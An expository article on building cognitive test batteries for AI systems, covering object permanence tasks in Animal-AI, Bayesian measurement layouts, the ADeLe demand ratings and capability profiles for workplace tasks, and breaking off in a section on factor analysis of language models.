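# Designing cognitive test batteries for AI systems: ordered scales, interacting capabilities, missing dimensions and uneven sampling

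## What a cognitive test battery measures, and four problems in building one

A cognitive test battery is a set of tasks for measuring the abilities of a person, an animal or an AI system, such as memory capacity, navigation and keeping track of things it can no longer see. Psychologists have long used these tests on infants and animals. Since 2019, a group of AI researchers and psychologists, many of them at the University of Cambridge, has been adapting them for AI systems.

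AI developers more often rely on benchmarks, large collections of problems that yield one average score. An average can rank two systems on that collection, but it is little help in predicting how either will do on a particular new problem or explaining why it failed an old one. A battery is meant to help with both, so its designers have to infer a system's abilities from its record of passes and failures.

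*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) uses one simple task to show why this is hard. A reward rolls leftwards behind a screen until it is completely hidden, and an agent (here, an AI system that moves around in a virtual arena) has to fetch it. The task looks like a test of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. An agent with object permanence ought to pass because it is seeking the reward, treats it as still being there, and can work out from the direction of the roll where it must be.

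An agent that fetches the reward may still lack object permanence. In training it may have earned rewards by going forward some number of steps and then turning left, and doing the same here would take it behind the screen whether or not anything had rolled there. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that has object permanence may steer badly, take a roundabout route and run out of time.

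Burden and colleagues call this the underdetermination of theory by behaviour, after an old problem in the philosophy of science. Several explanations fit the same observation, and the observation alone is not enough to choose between them. Repeating the same task would not help, because the forward-then-left routine would pass every time. Varying the task can rule some explanations out. If the reward rolls to the right, the routine fails. If the experimenter removes the screen, a poor navigator still fails, while an agent whose only weakness is object permanence now succeeds. Burden and colleagues use the word "triangulation" for narrowing down the explanation with several different tasks. Its limit is that a tester can rule out only the explanations that somebody has thought of and built a task for.

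### Instances, demands and capabilities

An *instance* is one test item, such as an exam question or an arena with the screen and the reward in particular places. Researchers record properties that vary between instances, such as the distance to the reward or how long it is out of sight. Each of these properties is a *dimension* (Burden and colleagues also call it a "meta-feature"). Some dimensions clearly make a task harder. Others, such as the colour of the screen, should make no difference, but for a machine they sometimes do.

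The *demand level* of an instance is how much of a given capability it requires. For example, a task with five objects to remember requires a memory that can hold at least five. A *capability* is a property of the system, not of the test, and determines how high a demand the system can usually meet. Researchers infer it from results because they can't observe it directly. A system's estimated levels on several capabilities make up its *capability profile*. A battery is a collection of instances whose demands vary enough to estimate that profile.

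Levels presuppose a scale, and scales differ in how much their numbers mean. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification in his 1946 paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. If we know only the placings in a race, we can tell that the runner who came second was faster than the one who came third, but not by how much. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. A rise from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is the same as a rise from 20 to 25, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios are also meaningful, and 20 metres is twice as far as 10. A later version of the scheme, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals. By that standard,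 a system that scores 80 percent on a test has done better than one that scores 40 percent, but this doesn't show that it is twice as able.

### The success curve

If a capability and a demand sit on the same scale, one can subtract the demand from the capability. The result is the *margin*, and the larger it is, the likelier success. The usual way to turn a margin into a probability is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. With *c* for the capability and *d* for the demand:

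P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − d)))

When capability and demand are equal, the margin is zero and the probability of success is exactly one half. The probability is about 73 percent at a margin of 1, 95 percent at 3, and 5 percent at −3. It approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches either. We can therefore define a system's capability as the demand level at which it succeeds about half the time.

Burden and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose navigation capability is 20 metres. It does excellently when the reward is much closer than 20 metres, succeeds about half the time at around 20 metres, and fails every time when the reward is far beyond that. The capability is easy to understand because it has the same unit as the distance to the reward. However, the choice of unit changes the predicted success rate. With distances in metres, the formula above gives the agent a 95 percent chance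 at 17 metres. With the same distances in centimetres, the margin grows from 3 to 300 and success becomes practically certain. Anyone fitting such a curve must therefore choose the unit carefully or add a parameter for the curve's steepness. The formula also relies on subtraction, which is valid only if differences on the scale are meaningful, so an ordinal scale is not enough.

The same definition works for language models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated test questions by how much knowledge of natural science each one requires, from level 0 to level 5 and above, and measured how often Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct answered correctly at each level. The fitted curve crosses 50 percent at level 4.3, which is the model's ability on this scale. At level 3 its odds are better than even, though it can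 still get questions wrong, and at level 5 they are worse.

The example also shows why a capability differs from a score. The model answered 62 percent of the roughly 3,800 questions in this analysis correctly. If the test included 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, the average would drop below 40 percent, although the model had not changed. The success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the capability estimate of 4.3. A score depends on both the system and the choice of questions, whereas a capability is meant to depend on the system alone, though methods may fall short of this in practice.

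### Animal-AI and the object permanence tasks

Burden and colleagues used tasks from Animal-AI, a virtual laboratory that looks like a simple video game. Its designers wanted to let researchers run animal experiments on AI systems. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), the paper that introduced it, describes how they mimicked the way an experimenter builds a test for an animal. The agent, which is one unit across, starts in a walled square arena 40 units on a side. Experimenters can add ramps, tunnels, blocks, movable boxes and other objects. Green and yellow balls stand in for food, and red zones, often called lava, stand in for an electric shock or something else an animal would avoid.

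In the updated version described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), the agent's reward starts at zero, drops slightly with every time step, rises when the agent reaches a good object and falls when it touches a bad one. The experimenter sets a time limit and a pass mark, so each episode ends in a pass or a fail. The platform comes with a library of ready-made experiments, including a testbed of 900 tasks on abilities such as spatial reasoning, working memory and tool use. This testbed was the hidden test in a public competition, the Animal-AI Olympics.

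O-PIAAGETS is the part of this library devoted to object permanence. Its name stands for Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites, and refers to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how infants search for hidden things. *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022) presents the battery. Its designs come from experiments on living subjects. Researchers have run versions of the hidden-reward task with infants, several species of primate and four species of parrot. The full battery has over 13,000 instances that require object permanence and over 250,000 basic ones that do not. Burden and colleagues used 2,188 instances, built around three types of task, in their 2023 study.

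In the cup task, which comes from a test battery for primates, the agent watches a reward drop out of sight into one of three walled compartments and must choose which ramp to climb. The ramps are one-way, so an agent that picks the wrong compartment cannot try another.

In the grid task, the agent watches the reward fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It must then go to the correct hole, although it can no longer see the reward.

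The chick task adapts experiments on day-old chicks that Chiandetti and Vallortigara published in 2011. A reward rolls away, the lights go out, and in the dark the reward veers to one side and stops behind a wall. When the lights return, the agent has to infer the reward's location from the fact that only one place in the arena could hide it.

Each type has control versions that keep the layout but leave the reward in view, for instance by using transparent walls or holes too shallow to hide anything. Burden and colleagues also added simple tasks on reaching a reward, using ramps and avoiding lava. A psychologist can usually assume that a chimpanzee values food and knows how to walk to it, but nobody can assume the same of an artificial agent. The 2019 paper makes the same point about steering around obstacles and pushing things.

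*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the combination of task types matters as much as the controls. An agent could pass the cup and grid tasks by going to where it last saw the reward and searching from there, without understanding that the reward still exists. The blackout in the chick task prevents that strategy from working. An agent that always heads behind the largest wall would pass many chick tasks, but its strategy would not help with three cups of equal width or a floor full of holes.

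They wrote a rule-following agent that approaches any reward it sees, backs away from lava and walks around walls. It cannot remember anything it has seen, so by design it has no object permanence. It still passed 49 percent of the chick tests, compared with 3 percent for agents that acted at random and 68 percent for children aged four to seven. Anyone who had run only the chick tests might have credited it with a fair amount of object permanence. It passed only 4 percent of the grid tests, compared with 58 percent of the grid controls.

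The children, by contrast, passed only 47 percent of their attempts at the cup control, in which the reward never leaves view, so hidden objects can't explain their failures there. This figure is rough because they played only one control of this type. Among the trained agents, one that used the Dreamer-v3 learning algorithm passed 70 percent of the grid controls and 6 percent of the grid tests. The gap suggests that hiding the reward causes the agent to fail, but part of it may arise because the agent had practised on those same controls and not on the tests.

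### The four problems

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Burden and colleagues list four considerations that guided their choice of tasks. They call these design criteria, a slightly odd name because all four describe difficulties. To support their claim that the battery satisfies the criteria, they show that each difficulty occurs in it.

Capabilities are hard to place on an ordinal scale because it is often unclear what affects the performance of humans and other animals on a task, and how much a given dimension matters. Hiding an object behind a screen for longer, for instance, might demand more object permanence or only more memory. Cognitive scientists also usually discuss object permanence as something a creature either has or lacks, which gives two levels at most, while the success curve requires many more.

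Another problem is that capabilities interact. Burden and colleagues describe the relations between them as complex and "heterarchical", meaning that they run in several directions rather than forming a single ranking from higher to lower. One test instance can require several capabilities at once. Object permanence, for example, relies on working memory and a sense of space, and passing a test of it often requires good navigation too. They conclude that the tester needs a carefully built model of how the capabilities combine, and propose a kind of Bayesian network called a measurement layout.

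Some instances have no value on some dimensions. For example, many of the arenas contain no screen, so their screen colour is undefined rather than unrecorded. Anyone studying whether agents react to screen colour still has to decide how to handle these arenas.

Finally, test instances are spread unevenly over the levels of a dimension, which biases the sample. The battery has 36 chick tests and 359 cup tests of object permanence, so an average over both mostly reflects how an agent performs on the cup tests.

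Burden and colleagues wrote this list for one battery in one virtual arena, but the same problems arise in language-model benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 such benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand. They first had to write an ordered scale for demands such as social understanding, with a description and example questions for every level. The ratings showed that benchmark questions often mix abilities. For example, a set of Chinese civil service exam questions that is supposed to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on almost every other ability in the scheme. Coverage was also uneven. Three benchmarks for reasoning about time stay within a narrow band of difficulty, and most of the 20 require no spatial reasoning and no modelling of other minds.

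It is also easy to find dimensions that are undefined for some questions. For example, the number of answer options is defined for multiple-choice questions but not for open ones. Zhou and colleagues instead record the probability that a guess is wrong, which is defined for both. It is 75 percent for a question with four options and close to 100 percent for a good open question.

These defects can make the same model look very capable or very weak, depending on the benchmark. Microsoft's researchers took part in this work, and the company's summary of it, *ADeLe*, reports that benchmarks labeled "reasoning" range from basic problem-solving to tasks that combine advanced logic, abstraction and specialist knowledge. It also reports that the same model can score above 90 percent on the easier benchmarks and below 15 percent on the harder ones.

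## The case for inferring capabilities from the demands of each task

A benchmark average depends heavily on the choice of questions, so one group of researchers describes what each question demands and infers what a system can do from where it succeeds and fails. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València, and Lucy Cheke, of Cambridge's psychology department, have developed this approach with John Burden, Ryan Burnell, Konstantinos Voudouris, Lexin Zhou, Jonathan Prunty and others.

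*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. An athlete who can clear two metres will fail at three. An 85 percent success rate on past attempts is much less useful on its own, because it depends on how high the bars were.

In this approach, the demands must come from an analysis of the task, and a system's profile must come from its own results. A tester therefore rates a distant reward as harder to reach because of what reaching it involves, not because many agents failed. Burden and colleagues object to methods that estimate abilities from a whole population of systems, because adding other systems to the comparison may then change a system's estimated ability. This would happen constantly in AI, where new systems arrive all the time.

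### From averages to grids

*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical self-driving cars with similar success rates. The first drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The second handles most weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. Owners of the first car can avoid most accidents by leaving it at home on foggy days. Owners of the second cannot avoid crashes this way, and they could not tell from the success rate which kind of car they had.

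The researchers looked for patterns of this kind in the results of the Animal-AI Olympics, the 2019 competition held in the virtual arena. They analysed the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which an agent has to fetch a reward in an open space. For each task they recorded the reward's size, its distance, and whether it starts in front of the agent or behind it, all of which should affect difficulty. They also recorded the reward's colour and whether it lies to the left or right, which should make no difference.

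An agent characteristic grid displays these results with distance along one side and size along the other, each divided into ranges. The colour of each cell shows how often the agent succeeded on the tasks in it. Averaging over cells instead of tasks gives a measure of capability that should stay the same if somebody adds a thousand easy tasks to one cell.

Two agents, Juohmaru and sparklemotion, had similar success rates on these tasks, but their grids for reward size and distance were very different. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and succeeded less often as they got smaller and farther away. Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern of size or distance. A grid for position showed that it did fairly well when rewards were on its left but not when they were on its right.

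Burnell and colleagues then set aside a quarter of the results and tested whether the dimensions helped predict them. Forecasts based on each agent's average success rate were wrong 33.6 percent of the time. Forecasts from a model given the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and front-or-back position were wrong 20.6 percent of the time. Mean squared error, which measures how far the forecast probabilities were from the actual outcomes, improved less, falling from 17.6 to 15.4 percent.

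A grid can show only two dimensions, which is a problem when several interact. Rain, for example, might affect a car's performance only when there is also fog and heavy traffic. A grid also doesn't show how an agent's abilities combined to produce a success.

### How a measurement layout works

Burden and colleagues designed the measurement layout to handle many dimensions and abilities at once. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the probability of the second depends on the value of the first.

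The tester starts with the observed dimensions of each instance, such as the distance to the reward or the time it is out of sight. The tester then adds the system's hidden profile, which includes its capabilities and can also include biases, such as a tendency to turn right, and a noise level for otherwise unexplained behaviour. Each capability has a range of possible values, which the tester usually treats as equally likely before looking at any results.

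The dimensions and the profile together determine a set of intermediate performances, which nobody observes directly. Navigation performance, for instance, is the probability that the agent copes with the navigation in one arena. A linking function calculates it, usually by subtracting the demand from the capability and applying the S-shaped success curve to this margin. If the agent has a relevant bias, the tester adds it to the margin. Another linking function turns the intermediate performances into a probability of passing the whole instance. When a task needs every capability, Burden and colleagues multiply the performances, so one very low value makes a pass unlikely.

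The calculation so far predicts results from a profile. To infer the profile from observed results, the tester uses Bayes' rule. The more likely a possible profile would have made those results, the more credible it becomes.

As an example with one capability, suppose a system's memory level can only be 1, 3 or 5, all equally likely at the start. The system passes an instance with a demand of 3 and fails one with a demand of 5. According to the success curve, a system at level 1 has a 12 percent chance of passing the first and a 98 percent chance of failing the second, so the probability of both results is about 12 percent. The corresponding chances are 50 and 88 percent at level 3, and 88 and 50 percent at level 5, which gives 44 percent in both cases. After rescaling to add up to 100 percent, the probabilities are 12 percent for level 1 and 44 percent each for levels 3 and 5. The results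 make level 1 unlikely but don't distinguish level 3 from level 5. More instances with a demand of 4 would do that best.

When tasks require several capabilities, the same rule combines results across tasks to narrow down which capabilities are weak. An agent that succeeds with visible rewards is less likely to have poor navigation, so its failures with hidden rewards are evidence of weak memory or object permanence.

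Real layouts have too many possible profiles to check individually. Burden and colleagues therefore used a sampling program that draws 2,000 profiles for each agent, drawing more probable profiles more often. The sample's average is the estimate, and the sample's spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. The tester can then run the calculation forward again to predict how the agent will perform on a new instance.

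### Two capabilities in the Animal-AI Olympics

The simplest published layout covers the same 68 competition entrants on 69 instances. Burden and colleagues knew nothing about how the agents worked. They gave each one a profile with two capabilities (navigation and vision), one bias (towards the left or right) and a noise level. Writing σ for the success curve, the formulas are:

side effect = bias × side

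navigation performance = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + side effect)

visual performance = σ(visual ability − smallness)

P(success) = (1 − noise) × navigation performance × visual performance + noise × ν

Here *side* is −1 for a reward on the left, 1 on the right and 0 in the centre. *Behind* is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, ½ for one to the side and 1 for one behind, so a reward behind the agent counts as 1.5 times as far away. *Smallness* runs from 0 for the largest rewards to 1.9 for the smallest, and distance runs from 0 to 5.3. These ranges also set the limits of the two abilities. The constant ν is one minus average performance, and the prediction moves closer to ν the noisier the agent is.

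Juohmaru passed 54 percent of these instances and sparklemotion passed 36 percent. The layout estimates Juohmaru's navigation at 2.50, its vision at 0.92 and its noise at 0.26, and sparklemotion's at 0.40, 0.59 and 0.31. With these estimates, the formulas give Juohmaru a 55 percent chance of success when a reward of the largest size is straight ahead at a distance of 1, and a 13 percent chance when a small reward (1.5) is behind it at a distance of 4. Sparklemotion's predicted chance drops only from 36 to 20 percent between the same two cases. This weaker effect of difficulty matches the lack of a pattern in its grid.

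Two entrants, Thursday and MadStorks, had similar success rates but different estimated biases. The layout estimates a bias of 1.14 for Thursday, so a reward on the right adds 1.14 to its navigation margin and a reward on the left subtracts the same amount. The estimate for MadStorks is only 0.19.

All of these estimates are uncertain. The estimate of Juohmaru's navigation ability has a standard deviation of 1.08 on a scale that ends at 5.3, so two standard deviations either way cover most of the scale. Sixty-nine instances are enough to tell a very good agent from a very bad one, but not enough to place an average agent precisely.

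The formulas also set the ceiling on visual performance too low. An agent with the highest possible visual ability, 1.9, gets a visual performance of only 87 percent for the largest reward and 50 percent for the smallest, although five entrants passed 99 percent of the instances. A parameter for the steepness of the curve would have avoided this. The low ceiling may be one reason for the mixed results when Burden and colleagues hid a fifth of the instances and predicted their outcomes from the rest. Over 15 repetitions, the layout's predictions beat the agent's average for entrants with success rates between 20 and 70 percent, which the researchers point out is where there is most variation to explain.

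### A blind test with invented agents

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition entrants, so good predictions can't show that the profiles are right. Burden and colleagues therefore used the object permanence battery to run a test in which the truth was known. They split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents by writing rules for how often each would pass, then used the rules to generate the agents' results. Team B received the results without the rules, built a layout and tried to work out what each agent was like.

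Some of the agents were simple reference points, such as one that passed every instance and one that passed half of them at random. A second group had object permanence and one specific weakness. One of these agents passed 95 percent of instances without lava and 10 percent of instances with it. A third group had object permanence only in certain types of task. Two "fraudsters" had no object permanence but imitated it by going to where they last saw the reward.

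Team B's layout included seven capabilities (object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and lava), a left-right bias and a noise level. For the agent that fails at lava, lava ability was estimated at 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly everything else was at or close to the maximum. Team B correctly concluded that the agent had object permanence but had trouble with lava.

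Team B described about 75 percent of the agents correctly. It recognised all the simple reference agents and most of those with one specific weakness, but missed both fraudsters and misread several agents whose behaviour depended on something the layout did not record. Its numerical estimates were rougher than its descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for each ability, the typical error was 0.15 for memory, 0.28 for object permanence and 0.38 for ramps.

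The researchers also compared predictions on unseen instances using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 percent scores 0.25. For the agent that fails at lava, predictions from its average success rate score 0.250, while predictions from the layout score 0.067.

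In Burden and colleagues' table, the layout predicts better than the average for 21 of the 30 agents, ties for four and does worse for five. This is a little less favourable than their description of the layout as consistently the better predictor. Three of the ties involve agents that succeed more or less at random, which leaves little or no pattern to find. The five losses all involve agents that pass at least 88 percent of instances. The researchers' main explanation for these losses is that the layout starts with few assumptions about any ability and needs a great many results before it predicts near-certain success.

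The comparison gave the average an advantage, because the unseen instances came from the same mix as the others. The researchers expect the average to do much worse when the mix changes, but did not test this. The layout's estimates were more accurate when it included every feature that an agent's rules used. For the 13 such agents, the typical error for object permanence was 0.13, compared with 0.28 for all 30. A trained agent may well fail for reasons that the layout leaves out. The layout can also predict an agent's results well without explaining them correctly. It achieved an excellent Brier score of 0.012 for one agent, but Team B misidentified that agent's weakness because the type of task was not among the recorded dimensions.

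### ADeLe and the demands of written questions

In a virtual arena, the experimenter places every reward and therefore knows how far away it is. Written questions come with no record of their demands, so Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, and had GPT-4o apply them. The resulting battery is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026.

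Eleven of the rubrics cover general abilities, including attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability: how unusual the question is, and how long a competent person would need to complete it. For example, getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it does not require better arithmetic.

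The questions belong to 63 tasks, and GPT-4o gave them nearly 290,000 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on common ratings through the Delphi method, a procedure for reaching consensus in a group. On an index where 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between their common ratings and GPT-4o's.

ADeLe estimates abilities more simply than a measurement layout does. It uses no intermediate performances, and Zhou and colleagues fit a separate success curve for each ability. Since most questions make several demands, a model might fail a question about chemistry because the reasoning is too hard. To limit this, at each level of a demand, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. This left about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions for the curve for Llama's knowledge of natural science.

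The study profiled 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four smaller ones that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. The newest date from late 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Among these 15, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at logic, working with quantities, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The finding about other minds rests on only about 300 questions.

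The researchers also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. For each model, they trained a predictor on each question's 18 demand ratings and the probability that a guess would be wrong. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other was a small Llama model trained further for this purpose.

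The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. Each model's score is the probability that the predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Further-trained Llama |
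|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the 19 demand ratings predicted results as well as the Llama predictor did. Training on the ratings took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama, although this excludes the work of rating the questions. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, the ratings predicted results better than Llama. Their probabilities were also more reliable, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for Llama.

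The advantage of the demand ratings over the Llama predictor varied by model. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings scored 0.826 for GPT-4o and the Llama predictor scored 0.740. For o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for the best models to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge them. If they are right, the battery needs harder questions as models improve.

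These results support the demand ratings more directly than the ability profiles, because the predictor does not use the estimated abilities. It is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that can pick up almost any pattern connecting the ratings with success. A model's ability profile may still explain its results, but the figures in the table do not depend on that profile.

### Profiles for choosing workplace tasks

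In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues combined the two methods, using rubrics to describe the questions and a measurement layout to infer the profiles. They wanted to help companies work out which tasks they can hand over to AI, because benchmark averages are a poor guide. They asked 410 employees in six areas of work which activities matter most in their jobs and which capabilities those activities require, then matched the answers with the profiles of six AI systems. The consulting company Accenture supported the research.

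The battery contains 19,535 instances from 22 existing benchmarks. The researchers started with 18 capabilities from cognitive science, such as working memory, planning and theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe and want). GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated how much each instance demands of each capability. The researchers dropped two capabilities because the raters did not agree on them, and merged others whose demands tended to rise and fall together, which left eight dimensions.

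The next table shows the estimates on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies a capability by about 2.7. "Integration and control" combines working memory, flexibility, pattern recognition and thinking about one's own thinking. "Instrumental reasoning" means reasoning about how objects, actions and events can bring about a result.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-5-nano | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
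|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.34 | 6.17 | 5.73 | 2.95 |
| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 2.59 | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Language | 5.03 | 4.96 | 2.90 | 2.22 | 4.93 | 4.07 |
| Integration and control | 4.90 | 5.06 | 2.92 | 4.19 | 2.21 | 2.91 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 2.98 | 3.06 |
| Planning and simulation | 4.25 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 1.34 | 0.03 | 2.31 |
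| Instrumental reasoning | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.05 | −0.51 |
| Object permanence | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.19 | 1.58 |
| Instances passed | 73.3% | 68.4% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 48.7% | 44.8% |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that the systems have similarly shaped profiles. Most are strong on facts, language and social understanding and weak on objects and their uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stands out for planning, where its estimate is 4.25 and the next highest is 2.37. Stronger systems have appeared since. The study also tested each model by itself and on text, but companies often give models tools and external memory, which may make up for some of the weaknesses.

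The estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was 59.0 percent on instances that require semantic memory and 56.8 percent on those that require instrumental reasoning, but the corresponding capability estimates are 5.59 and 1.22. Accuracy is similar because more than 90 percent of instances require each capability, so the two groups largely overlap. The model has to separate the capabilities by using how success changes with the level of each demand and by assuming a rule for how capabilities combine.

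The researchers tested the procedure on 20 simulated agents, and it recovered the shape of their profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. However, they generated the agents' results with the same rule they used to analyse them, so, as they acknowledge, the test does not show whether real systems follow that rule.

Estimating a system's overall capability was harder. The model includes a constant that raises or lowers the chance of success on every instance. Adding a point to all of a system's capabilities and adjusting the constant to match leaves the predictions unchanged. When the researchers gave each simulated agent its own constant, the correlation between its true and estimated overall level was only 0.12. Using a single constant for all the agents raised the correlation to 0.98.

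Because of the shared constant, overall levels are now relative to the other systems in the analysis, and adding or removing a system may shift them. Burden and colleagues objected to this dependence. Their own layouts have no such constant, so a navigation ability of 20 metres always means even odds of success at 20 metres. For Prunty and colleagues, one system's results alone can provide only the shape of its profile.

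### How much the tester has to know

Burden and colleagues say the biggest challenge in building measurement layouts is the need for detailed domain knowledge and good batteries. A tester has to decide which dimensions matter, which capabilities they require, and whether strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. Even experts overlook relevant dimensions. Team B knew the object permanence battery, but its layout left out the colour of the screens and whether the reward was visible when the agent had to choose. The researchers find it encouraging that the layout was useful despite these gaps.

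They recommend building layouts in stages. If the estimates remain very uncertain, the tester either needs more instances or has left out an important capability or bias. The advice is sensible, but uncertainty does not reliably reveal these problems. In the blind test, the layout estimated near-maximal object permanence for both fraudsters with very little uncertainty.

Specialists write a rubric once, and a language model can then apply it to any number of questions. But someone still has to choose the 18 demands and decide what counts as a high level of each, and those decisions draw mostly on how people solve problems. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where a human relies on planning and practised skills, while an AI system may produce the same code largely by matching statistical patterns. They conclude that only results from real use can show where descriptions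 based on people fail for machines.

Burden and colleagues try to avoid this difficulty by describing what a task requires without assuming anything about how the system works inside. This is convincing for physical properties, since a reward 20 metres away is equally far for every agent. It is less convincing for a demand such as theory of mind. Saying that a question requires theory of mind assumes that no system can reliably answer it without that ability, but a system that has seen thousands of similar questions might.

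### Language models as raters of tests for language models

Prunty and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that it is somewhat circular to use a language model to describe the demands of questions then used to evaluate language models. If a question confuses a model, the model might rate it as very demanding and also answer it wrongly. The rating would then reflect that model's weaknesses as well as the nature of the question.

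They reply that rating and being tested are separate roles, because the rater only applies a rubric written by human experts, and that earlier research found language model judges agree well with people. But some models had both roles. Gemini 3 Flash is one of the two raters and one of the six systems in the study. GPT-4o rated every question in ADeLe and was one of the 15 models tested.

The circularity probably does little harm in ADeLe. Its ratings agree closely with those of the five people. They also predict the successes of models from other companies on benchmarks not used to train the predictor, which would be hard to explain if the ratings mainly recorded GPT-4o's own difficulties. The ratings predicted GPT-4o's answers better than any other model's, which could suggest bias, but on familiar tasks GPT-4o was also the easiest model to predict for the two methods that did not use its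 ratings.

The ratings in the workplace study have weaker support. Averaging the ratings of two language models from different companies should cancel out some of their individual biases. But among the capabilities that the researchers kept, the correlation between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.81 for theory of mind to 0.38 for mental simulation, the ability to imagine what different actions might lead to. The models may also agree because they learned from similar text. As evidence that the models' ratings would agree with people's, Prunty and colleagues rely on studies of other rating tasks. A panel of people could check this more directly by applying the new rubrics to a sample of the 19,535 instances, as Zhou and colleagues had a panel do for theirs.

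## The case for letting results from many systems set the scale

ADeLe and the workplace study both depend on people deciding in advance what makes a question hard. In an older method that avoids this decision, psychologists give many tests to many people and use the pattern of results to work out which questions are hard and which tests measure the same thing. AI researchers can now do the same with language models, because hundreds exist and many have results on the same benchmarks. These methods are *population-based*, meaning that the estimate for one system depends on which other systems the researchers tested.

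The great attraction of population-based methods, which set the scale from the results of many systems, is that nobody needs a theory of what each question demands. People who write rubrics can misjudge what is hard for a machine. Under a population-based method, a question counts as hard if strong models keep failing it, whatever the reason. The two main methods are factor analysis, which looks for the abilities behind a set of scores, and item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system.

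### Factor analysis

The psychologist Charles Spearman developed factor analysis in the early 1900s, after noticing that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in unrelated ones. He proposed that a single trait, general intelligence or *g*, influenced performance in all subjects.

The analysis starts with a table of scores, with one row per system and one column per test. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, then looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced these correlations. A test's *loading* on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor.

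Suppose scores on a vocabulary test correlate at 0.72 with logic scores and 0.63 with arithmetic scores, and logic and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.56. If one factor accounts for all three correlations, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings on that factor. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for logic and 0.7 for arithmetic fit exactly. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so this factor explains 81 percent of the variance in vocabulary, 64 percent in logic and 49 percent in arithmetic, or 65 percent on average.

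Real data never fit this neatly, so researchers add factors until another one would explain little more than noise. There are several rules for when to stop, and they sometimes give different numbers of factors. With two or more factors, many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. Researchers usually choose the set in which each test loads mainly on one factor, then name each factor themselves, based on the tests that load on it.

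### How many factors language models show

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explain 82 percent of the variance. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Two of the researchers, Burnell and Hernández-Orallo, also helped develop the demand-based approach.

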